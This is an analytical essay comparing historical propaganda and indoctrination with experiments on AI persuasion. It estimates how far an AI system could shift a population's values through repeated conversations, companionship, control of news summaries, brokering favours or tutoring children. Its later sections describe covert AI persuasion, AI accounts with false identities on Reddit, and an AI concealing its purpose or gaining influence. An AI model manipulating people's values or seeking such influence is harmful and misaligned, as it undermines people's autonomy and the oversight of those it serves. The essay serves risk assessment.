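Hostility to Jews seems to have survived in some German towns for centuries, while most of the change produced by a conversation with a chatbot disappears within a year. The effects of many other attempts at persuasion fall between these extremes. The entries below on rival messages and earlier views are rough judgements, because few studies measured either.

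| Case | Exposure | Audience | Compulsory attention | Rival messages | Fit with earlier views | Effect | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi schools and youth groups | Up to 12 years | Children | Yes | Almost none | Close in some towns | 4 to 6 points more committed anti-Semites | 51 to 61 years after |
| East German socialism | 40 years | All ages | In schools | Western television | Fairly close | 10 points more support for state help for the sick, not all due to the regime | 27 years after |
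| New Chinese textbooks | 3 years | Teenagers | Yes | Few | Mixed | 0.25 standard deviations more trust in officials | 1 to 4 years after |
| Foreign news in Beijing | 18 months | Students | No, but paid quizzes | State media | Mixed | Trust in government 1.6 lower (0 to 10 scale) | As access ended |
| RTLM in Rwanda | About a year | Mostly adults | No | Few | Unknown | About 10% of participants in the genocide (disputed) | During the genocide |
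| *New Dawn* in Rwanda | 1 year | Adults | No, but group sessions | Few | Poor | Chance of advising marriage within the group down from 50% to 40% | At the end |
| Radio Rwanda | About 10 years | Adults | No | Few | Poor | Private offers to the other group 47% higher | Still on air |
| Fox News by 2000 | Up to 4 years | Adults | No | Many | Mixed | 0.4 to 0.7 points more Republican votes | Still on air |
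| CNN for Fox viewers | 1 month | Adults | No, but paid | Many | Poor | 6 to 7 points on single questions, many later faded | After payments stopped |
| Early campaign contact | Minutes | Adults | No | Many | Mixed | 3 to 6 points, then little or none | Later in the campaign |
| Brazilian soap operas | Years | Women of childbearing age | No | Few | Unknown | 6% fewer births | Still on air |
| Gender lessons in Haryana | 20 hours | Pupils | Yes | Many | Poor | 0.16 standard deviations | 2 years after |
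| Ethics as an alternative to religion in West Germany | Years | Pupils | Yes | Churches | Mixed | 0.07 standard deviations less religious | Up to decades after |
| Doorstep conversations | 10 minutes | Adults | No | Many | Mixed | More than 14 years of change in attitudes to gay people | 3 months after |
| Ban on German in American schools | School years | Children | Yes | Family and church | Poor | Backlash: army volunteering 7 points lower | About 20 years after |
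| Open conversation with AI | 14 minutes | Adults | No, but paid | Many | Mixed | 12.9 points, then 1.9 | 5 to 10 months after |
| Covert persuasion by AI | 8 weeks | Adults | No | Many | Poor | 1 point | At the end |

The effects cannot be ranked by size because they are measured in different units. A point is one percent of people in the result for Nazi schools, but one step on a 100-point opinion scale in the result for open conversations with AI. The effects on births and army volunteering can't be converted into either unit.

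The persuasion rate makes some studies of voting easier to compare. Fox News moved the vote by 0.4 points, the independent Russian channel NTV by 2.2 and free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* by 11.2. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate persuasion rates of 11.6, 10.2 and 20 percent, which are much closer together because they account for the very different shares of voters the three reached. Even so, they call estimates of persuasion "hard to compare" across methods and outcomes in the later version of their survey.

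In seven of the 17 cases, researchers took their last measurement while the messages continued or just as they stopped, so those cases give no evidence about whether the effect lasted.

### Five possible conditions

Persuasion might last longer when the message agrees with what people already believe, because their neighbours keep confirming it. The best evidence for this is Nazi schooling, which had the largest effect in towns where anti-Semitic parties had once done well. The Haryana classes are evidence against it, because they challenged common local views and most of their effect remained after two years.

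How firmly people hold a view may matter more than which view it is. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study of a new yogurt in which one extra television advertisement a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never tried the product. The advertisement's effect on households that had tried it was a fifth as large and could have been due to chance. Pupils in Haryana may have been easier to persuade because they had not yet settled their views.

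That would also explain why propaganda might affect young people more. Germans born in the 1930s were more anti-Semitic in old age than those born before 1920, who were already adults when they encountered Nazi propaganda. But in East Germany, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that socialism had the largest effect on older people, who had lived under it longest. Selective migration may explain some of that pattern, but adult experience also had a large influence in other communist countries.

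The Beijing experiment is the best evidence that controlling information helps persuasion last. Reading a little foreign news lowered students' trust in the government, which suggests that censorship had been keeping it high. West Germany's school reform suggests that such control isn't required. Churches remained free to teach and preach, yet adults who had gone to school under the new rules were still slightly less religious, in some cases decades later.

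Control may also matter more for creating a view than for keeping it. Voigtländer and Voth found more anti-Semitism in the towns where Nazi indoctrination had worked best, even among people born after 1975. The difference was larger than those towns' voting before the First World War would predict. The researchers see this as a lasting effect of the indoctrination, although it could also reflect older local hostility that the votes did not capture.

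Mass persuasion clearly has a larger immediate effect when people are induced to pay attention. In Beijing, free access to foreign news clearly changed political attitudes only when it came with newsletters and paid quizzes. But when researchers paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, many of the changes in their views seem to have faded after the payments stopped.

Social or material enforcement means that people gain by conforming or suffer for refusing. East Germany is the strongest evidence that enforcement can make value change last, because the state controlled jobs, wages and welfare, and support for state provision outlived the regime. The clearest evidence against this is the American ban on German, which produced the only backlash in the table. Coppock (2016) looked for backlash against information alone in 20 experiments and found that no group, whether defined by demographics or prior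 attitudes, moved away from the evidence it saw. In most cases the changes lasted at least ten days.

### Conditions that occur together

In all five cases where attention was fully compulsory, the audience was at school. No other institution in the table could make people listen for years, so we cannot separate the effects of youth and compulsory attention in these cases. Researchers paid adults for their attention, but never for more than a few months.

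Control of information and enforcement also tend to occur together, because a government that can silence its rivals can usually punish dissent. Nazi Germany had both, as well as a young audience that had to listen and, in many towns, existing prejudice. In East Germany, the effects of teaching are also hard to separate from those of experience. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* names the teaching of communist virtues in schools as one possible cause of the gap between East and West German attitudes, but people who had those lessons also lived with the welfare system that the lessons praised.

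The Haryana program met only some of these conditions. Its pupils were young and had to attend, but nobody censored other views or punished disagreement. An effect can therefore last two years without censorship or punishment, though nobody knows whether it would last fifty years.

The opposite test would apply control and enforcement to adults, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier described a similar case to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours. By Mercier's account, hardly any converted, and those who claimed to have converted mainly wanted the mistreatment to stop. The captors were enemies and the conditions were extreme, so the case is a poor guide to how adults respond to their own government.

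### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller offered an explanation for part of this pattern in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, people have to notice and understand a message before accepting or rejecting it. They answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

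*Testing the RAS Model*, which applies the theory to the free trade debate in Canada's 1988 election, explains that people who follow politics closely are much more likely to receive messages. They are also better at rejecting them. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of its axioms, people resist an argument that conflicts with their political leanings only if they know enough to recognise the conflict. The two steps combine as follows:

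chance of changing someone's mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Suppose 10 percent of inattentive people receive a message and 80 percent of those accept it, so 8 percent change their minds. Among very attentive people, 90 percent receive it but only 10 percent of those accept it, so 9 percent change their minds. Among moderately attentive people, half receive it and half of those accept it, so 25 percent change their minds, the most of the three groups.

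The balance of competing messages matters too. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, writes that moderately informed American liberals became more supportive of the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1966 because the message in favour of it was louder. Highly informed liberals turned against the war because they had picked up the newer, quieter message opposing it.

The model fits many of the cases. Free internet access in Beijing failed at the first step, because few students read the news. Canvassers in general elections mostly fail at the second, because voters already know which side they are on. Compulsory lessons without competition avoid both problems. The model also explains why effects fade, since a conversation from ten months ago no longer comes to mind easily.

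Zaller's book is weaker on values. He admits that he did not consider in it how deeply people are committed to their opinions. He cites evidence that voters who adopt their party's position during a campaign do not base their vote on it in that election. Views on abortion are much firmer. In a survey that questioned the same Americans in 1982 and 1997, their answers on abortion were almost as stable as their party loyalties (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively). As the parties moved apart on the issue, some people, especially women, changed their party rather than their view on abortion.

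The model also doesn't explain why the effects of the Haryana lessons lasted so much better than those of conversations with AI. It cannot explain why a ban would strengthen the identity it was meant to weaken, because a person in the model who rejects a message keeps their old view.

### Checking messages and their sources

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people evolved to be careful about what others tell them. He told 80,000 Hours that people compare any new claim with what they already believe and tend to reject it if it doesn't fit. A good argument can overcome this resistance, and so can trust in a source that seems competent and has a reason to be honest. In experiments where people estimate something such as the length of the Nile and then hear another person's figure, they move about a third of the way towards it.

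Advertisements and propaganda rarely leave room for a proper argument, and audiences suspect the sender's motives. Mercier therefore expects mass messages to succeed mainly when they agree with what people already believe. Conversation allows for argument, which fits the results from doorstep and chatbot conversations. Trust also appears to matter, since telling people a chatbot's goal and instructions halved its effect.

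Mercier also distinguishes beliefs that guide behaviour from beliefs that people sincerely hold but seldom act on. He says religious converts often join a group for its company and adopt its doctrines later. This may help explain why the evangelical course in the Philippines changed people's church membership for longer than it changed the strength of their faith.

But people do not always check a source's motives. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe research on stock analysts whose employers also did business with the companies they rated. Large investors ignored these analysts' advice to buy, while small investors seem to have taken it at face value. People talking with AI also found it very hard to recognise false claims.

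Nazi schooling is harder for Mercier to explain, because it had a substantial effect even in towns where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes. He could reply that children had good reason to trust their teachers. But if trust can explain any success after the fact, his theory predicts little unless researchers measure trust beforehand.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* objects that the failures of modern propaganda reveal little about how human judgement evolved, because early humans had no mass media. This objection weakens Mercier's evolutionary argument more than his observation that mass persuasion is difficult.

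Both theories mainly explain why people accept a message, and neither explains well why some accepted views last for decades. The earlier evidence on towns and families suggests that these views last partly because other people keep repeating them after the campaign ends.

### Which cases researchers study

Striking results are more likely to attract researchers and editors. Mercier says that psychologists and the public are drawn to examples of irrationality because they find them more interesting than ordinary good judgement. DellaVigna and Gentzkow call their review selective, so its persuasion rates are not a representative sample.

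One remedy is to analyse every test, whatever it found. Hewitt, Coppock and colleagues (2024) did this with all 146 advertising experiments that American campaigns had run on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements worked better than others, but the differences were small.

No such archive exists for regimes and school systems. Few researchers would look for traces of a forgotten campaign half a century later, and they could only find them if a survey had happened to ask the right questions. All four cases in the table with measurements more than ten years afterwards show an effect. This may be because exposure was long, or because of how researchers found the cases.

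Published studies can make lasting effects look much more common than they are if researchers publish more of the successes. Suppose that 10 of 100 campaigns have lasting effects, and that researchers publish studies of eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Lasting effects would then appear in 8 of the 17 published cases, or 47 percent, although only 10 percent of all the campaigns had them.

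Experiments that follow up their participants regardless of the first result are less vulnerable to this problem, and their findings are more mixed. The effect in Haryana lasted, while most early campaign contact had no detectable effect at follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to recontact everyone from their experiments. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a human, and the AI remained more persuasive after the researchers accounted for those who did not return.

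Focusing on well-known cases can also exaggerate backlash. The ban on German in Indiana and Ohio is well known because it backfired, but English-only school laws across the United States had very little effect on average.

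## How far an AI could shift values through communication alone

An AI optimizer is an AI system that chooses its messages to move people towards a target set of values. If it worked through communication alone, it could not jail critics or force children to attend lessons, as a government can. Nobody has tested such a system on a whole population, so any estimate has to combine measurements from separate studies. How far it could shift values depends mostly on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which researchers have not yet established.

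### One conversation

The simplest estimate multiplies four quantities:

lasting average shift = reach × take-up × immediate shift × retained share

Reach is the share of the population that the AI can contact. The last two quantities are the immediate shift and the shift that remains later. In the debater and canvasser experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, these were 12.9 points on a 100-point scale and 1.9 points after about ten months.

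| Who has one conversation with the AI | Reach | Take-up | Average shift after ten months, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 1.9 |
| Users of an assistant who discuss the subject with it (invented shares) | 50% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Voters who answer a campaign's text message | 100% | 1.7% | 0.03 |

The last row uses the reply rate that Tadepalli cites from the 2026 midterms, and even that may be too high. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. At that rate, which is less than 1 percent, the average shift would fall to 0.02 points.

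Better models would not change these figures much. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that a tenfold increase in a model's computing power raises its persuasive effect by about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would raise the immediate shift from 12.9 to 17.7 points and the shift remaining after ten months from 1.9 to 2.6. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness.

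The formula also has no term for values, since the 12.9 points are a shift in people's views of particular policies. If, for example, a tenth of such a shift reflected a change in underlying values, the figure in the top row would fall to 0.2 points. No study has measured that fraction, and it could be zero.

### Repeated conversations

Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, so an AI persuader could talk with the same person many times. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* that a persuader's effect doesn't need to be permanent if people trust it and come back before the effect wears off.

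Suppose that everyone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject. Each conversation moves them by *a* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift is *a* after the first conversation, *a* + *ar* after the second and *a* + *ar* + *ar*² after the third. It keeps growing towards a limit:

level just after a conversation = a ÷ (1 − r)

An earlier study by Hackenburg's team found that about 40 percent of the effect remained after one month, so *r* would be 0.4. If the later fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points happened at a constant rate over ten months, *r* would be 0.83. With *a* at 12.9, the limit is about 21 points in the first case and 74 in the second.

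The effects of repeated conversations can't add up in full for most people, because someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale can move only 50 points. Each conversation might instead cover the same fraction of the remaining distance. For a person at 50, a shift of 12.9 points is 26 percent of the way to 100, and the next conversation would cover 26 percent of what remained. Or each new conversation might only restore the effect of the first, because people have already heard the arguments.

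| What each monthly conversation does | Level if 40% survives each month | Level if 83% survives each month |
|---|---|---|
| Adds its full effect | 21.5 | 74 |
| Covers the same fraction of the distance left (starting at 50) | 18 | 33 |
| Restores the effect of the first | 13 | 13 |

These figures illustrate how much the result depends on the assumption about accumulation. With the same conversations and rate of fading, the last column ranges from 13 to 74 points.

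The rate of fading is also uncertain. The confidence interval for the ten-month effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the figure of 74 could be anywhere from 44 to 101, and 101 exceeds the length of the scale. The rate probably isn't constant either. If 60 percent of an effect disappears in the first month and the rest fades slowly enough to leave 1.9 points after ten months, full addition gives 62 points.

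The eight-week trial by Kalla and co-authors suggests that small hidden nudges have little cumulative effect, but it didn't test repeated open conversations. Many participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had several conversations, 2.7 on average, but each one within an experiment was about a different issue.

*Talk2AI* (2026) describes more suitable data. It followed 770 people, chosen to represent the adult population of Italy, through four rounds of persuasive conversations with AI and measured persuasion in each session. Four rounds could do much to show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If everyone talked with the AI about one subject every month and 83 percent of the shift survived until the next conversation, opinion would be 40 points from its starting place after the fourth, provided each conversation added its full effect to what remained. It would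 be only 13 points away if each conversation just restored what had faded. A trial would need a comparison group to show this.

Even the largest shift would last only if the AI kept renewing it. If the conversations stopped at 74 points and the shift kept fading at the same rate, 11 points would remain after ten months and less than one after two years.

### What past indoctrination can bound

Regimes and school systems have had people's attention for years, so their results might show how far long exposure can go. Stretching the original scales to 100 points makes a few of them roughly comparable with the conversations:

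| Case | Change on the original scale | Change on a 100-point scale | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood under the Nazis, hostility to Jews | 0.20 to 0.35 (scale of 1 to 7) | 3 to 6 | More than 50 years after |
| New Chinese textbooks, trust in local government | 0.23 (five-point scale) | 6 | 1 to 4 years after |
| Foreign news in Beijing, trust in central government | 1.6 (scale of 0 to 10) | 16 | As access ended |
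| One conversation with AI, policy views | 1.9 (scale of 0 to 100) | 1.9 | 5 to 10 months after |

The first row may be an upper limit. Twelve years of Nazi schooling, propaganda and terror left a difference of 3 to 6 points, and an AI that could only talk would presumably leave a smaller one.

This argument has two weaknesses. The surveys measure the beliefs that remained after half a century of official condemnation, whereas an AI optimizer might never have to stop its persuasion. Nazi teaching was also crude, because it gave millions of children the same lesson, could not answer an individual pupil's doubts, and had little means of finding out which lessons worked.

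An AI could learn from the results of its own attempts at persuasion. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people reported their opinions afterwards. That is more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg's team used to train a model to pick the most persuasive reply. That training helped leading commercial models only slightly, so it is hard to guess how much a far larger dataset would help. Barnes also concedes that opinions given straight after a conversation are a poor guide to lasting change. An AI could train on follow-up surveys instead, but it would have to wait months for each result, or years if it were trying to change a value.

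The crudeness of past propaganda may also have limited its effect less than it seems. In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, tailoring messages to each person added little. The AI's advantage over human persuaders came mostly from speed, which matters less in a school that has thousands of hours with its students.

The historical cases therefore don't give an upper or lower limit on what an AI could do through communication alone. Their effects came partly from coercion, but they also relied on one-to-many methods, which may be less effective than those an AI could use. They are still a useful reference point. The two state programmes in the table had years of compulsory attention and left single-digit differences, so anyone who predicts a lasting shift of 30 or 40 points from an AI needs to explain why it would be so much more effective.

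### The change in opinion on same-sex marriage

Much larger changes have happened without coercion. In Gallup's polls, Americans' support for legal recognition of same-sex marriages rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2023, an average of about 1.6 percentage points a year. Support then slipped to 68 percent by 2025.

Generational replacement cannot explain this change. If adult life lasts 60 years, as in the earlier example, new adults would have had to be 98 percentage points more supportive than the people they replaced. A great many adults must have changed their minds, even though opponents were free to argue against it and had the support of large churches and, for most of the period, one of the two main parties.

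This shows that a population's views can change a lot in a generation, and it is evidence against the idea that adult opinion is fixed. But no single persuader planned or controlled the change, and much of it came from experience rather than messages. Gay people came out to their families and colleagues. Same-sex couples in Massachusetts could marry from 2004, and their neighbours could see that little else changed. An AI cannot create such experiences by talking, though it could draw attention to them.

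The change may also have been easier because it appealed to values that most Americans already held, such as fairness and commitment to a spouse. If so, people largely changed how they applied their values. An AI might have a similar advantage only if it promoted something that fit its audience's existing values.

One conversation with every adult would leave a shift of about 1.9 points after ten months, which is close to one year of the change in American opinion on same-sex marriage. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average shift on a scale and the second is a change in the share of people. The change on same-sex marriage also continued for a quarter of a century, while the effect of the conversation was still fading when researchers last measured it.

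### Why the effect might stay small

Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, says that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, whether it is used to win votes or to help people quit smoking.

Tadepalli argues that experiments test persuasion under unusually easy conditions. Participants have volunteered their time, they trust the AI by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. A canvasser, by contrast, has to get people's attention before they close the door. He also doubts that anybody changed their mind because of a post from an unknown account in a campaign that used hundreds of fake accounts to argue against American limits on chip exports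 to China. NPR found that some people who sell political texting expect AI to revolutionise it, while others think campaign texts are annoying whoever writes them.

Trust could become a larger obstacle as persuasion spreads. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people what a chatbot was trying to achieve, its effect fell by about half, with an estimated drop on all 60 issues tested. If an AI's purpose became known and each conversation moved people by 6.3 points instead of 12.9, the figures in the top row of the table on repeated conversations would drop from 21.5 and 74 points to about 10 and 36. An AI that talked with millions of people for years would struggle to hide its purpose, because users could compare what it had told them.

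Barnes, who is more worried overall, adds an evolutionary reason for doubt. People who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in the past, so an untrusted stranger should have few simple ways to change someone's behavior. She also notes that only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. If a short exposure to the right message could convert people, more of them should have switched.

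The sceptics' evidence is strongest for messages from strangers. Tadepalli leaves out other means of influence, such as an AI controlling what a platform recommends, because he wants to know whether laboratory results on direct argument carry over to real life.

### Why it might be larger

Barnes thinks lack of time is the main limit on human persuaders. A canvasser gets a few minutes with each voter, whereas friends and partners have years. She expects friends and partners to influence people's views much more than canvassers do, though she admits good data are scarce. An AI could spend as long with each person as a friend does.

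She describes two forms this might take. Someone might become emotionally attached to an AI companion within months, and it might then affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. An AI assistant might earn people's trust by being right about everyday matters they can check, and they would then rely on it for matters they can't. They might let it summarise the news and find it inconvenient to switch to another product.

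In 2021 she gave each of these a 30 percent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15 percent chance to a stronger capability, an AI that could win the trust of about half the people who talked with it, even after they were warned that it might lie. She called these "very made-up numbers". They are estimates of what AI could do, and don't cover how many people would use it or how far their values would move.

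The idea that companionship persuades has some support, since social media creators seemed to have more influence when viewers trusted them. But participants in the AI experiments were talking with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that results may differ within existing relationships. They meant that AI might not outdo a trusted friend, but for the same reason, an AI that had become a trusted friend might be more persuasive than the AI in their study.

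Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argued in 2020 that people would use persuasive AI on themselves and their own communities. A believer might choose a chatbot that strengthens his faith, and a party might use one to keep its members loyal, so getting people to use the technology would not be an obstacle. Ideologies would keep their followers more reliably and spread more easily, which could make public debate worse even if nobody converted to anything new. Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, but thought that even an advantage of a few percent could matter to rival movements.

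*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes a way to persuade people without manipulation. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them truthfully that it would benefit them. One persuader has only so much to offer, but a persuader who knows what everybody wants can arrange trades between other people and take a share of the gains. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the American Senate treated all 203 committee seats as available to trade. He found senators the seats they wanted, and they owed him for it, though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

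An AI could do this for millions of people. Each person it helped would have reason to tell it more, which would let it find better deals. Everyone might prefer that the AI had less power, but a person who refused its help would lose a great deal and barely slow its rise.

Binder's argument is a better explanation of how an AI could gain influence than of how it could change values. Johnson's colleagues voted as he wished without coming to share his convictions. Arranging favours also goes beyond communication, since it gives people a material reward. But rewards can eventually affect values. East Germans seem to have learned to expect state provision more from living with it than from hearing it praised. People who depended on an AI to solve their problems might likewise come to believe that an AI should solve them.

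Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a position between these camps. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes deceiving people, building relationships and directing attention. Experiments suggest that AI is at the upper end of this range or above it, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside experiments.

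Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what AI can do, partly because researchers follow ethical rules. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions, the accounts changed more minds than 98 percent of human users. OpenAI had earlier placed the same model at about the 78th percentile, based on contractors' ratings of its arguments. The Zurich accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. But people who post on that forum are asking others to challenge their views, so the experiment avoided the problem of getting people's attention, as laboratory studies do.

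If AI performed only as well as the professional canvassers in the debater study, each conversation would move opinion by 6.9 points. Monthly conversations whose effects added up in full would then move it by about 12 or 40 points, depending on how quickly the effects fade. Linch's estimate therefore roughly halves the illustrative shift, while the assumption about how effects add up can change it more than fivefold.

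### Rival AIs, one dominant assistant and AI teachers

How far an AI optimizer could shift people's values also depends on who else is talking to them. The table gives rough judgements for three settings, on a 100-point scale.

| Setting | Average shift while persuasion continues | What might remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs promote different values | Close to zero, though groups may move apart | Little overall |
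| One assistant dominates | 1 to 33 points on a particular attitude, probably less on a value | Up to about 5 points after ten months |
| AI teaches children from an early age | 3 to 6 points among those taught, possibly more | Perhaps much of it, for decades |

If rival AIs of similar ability reach the same people, their effects should largely cancel out, as evidence for and against a higher minimum wage did in earlier experiments. Binder suggests people might also have a guardian AI to compare others' offers. He doubts the competition would stay even, because an AI with a small lead could use its gains to widen that lead. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect whoever has the most capable system to have an advantage, which may mean the richest campaigns or governments.

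Competition for customers could also lead companies to offer AI that agrees with its users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50 percent more often than other people did. Users trusted these chatbots more and became more convinced that their own opinions were right. Competing assistants of this kind would leave average values unchanged but make each group harder to persuade. In Barnes's extreme scenario, society consists of isolated groups that can no longer reason together.

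Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Kokotajlo that an AI promoting very strange values would be at a disadvantage against others promoting values that people find attractive. The most attractive values are probably close to those already common, so competition would protect people from bizarre goals. The values that spread most easily might still be bad, however, and Christiano thought it reasonable to care about where such a process leads.

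A dominant assistant would have far greater reach and no rival of equal standing. The table's low estimate comes from the trial of covert persuasion. The high estimate assumes that everyone agrees to monthly open conversations and that the effects partly add up. Users who noticed a campaign could refuse to discuss the subject. They could also stop using the assistant, unless it had become too useful to give up.

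Such an assistant might shift values more by selecting information than by arguing. The Beijing experiment suggests how much blocked news can matter, and an assistant that summarised everybody's news could withhold stories as effectively as a censor. Huxiu's commentary makes a similar point about an AI that becomes the only way people shop, search and get political news. Even if each conversation had a small effect, frequent use by many people would give the AI's owner great power. The owner could also decide which positions the AI would argue for and which it would refuse to defend, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

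AI teachers would have the most time with their audience, and attendance would be compulsory. The evidence on how long their influence could last comes from human teachers, such as those in Haryana and Nazi Germany. The table's range of 3 to 6 points comes from Nazi Germany and the Chinese textbooks. An AI tutor could exceed that range by answering each child's objections, or fall short of it if the state did not punish dissent.

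In Barnes's central scenario, AI tutors are not much better at indoctrination than existing teachers and textbooks, although replacing teachers who disagree with the official line helps a little. In her pessimistic scenario, authoritarian states run multi-year studies to find out which teaching methods produce loyal adults. In democracies, parents might choose tutors that reflect their own views. Demand for these tutors could be high, since around 40 percent of Americans in 2016 said they would be upset if their child married a supporter of the other party. These tutors would make children more like their parents, and differences between families would last longer.

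Teaching changes a population slowly because it reaches only one cohort at a time. If AI teachers moved every new cohort 6 points for life, and a sixtieth of the adult population were replaced each year, the average adult would have moved 2 points 20 years after the first of these pupils grew up, and 6 points after 60 years. An error would be easy to correct in the early years, when most adults would still have grown up without such teachers. Christiano observed that changes in values may be impossible to reverse later, since the people who hold the new values would not want to go back.
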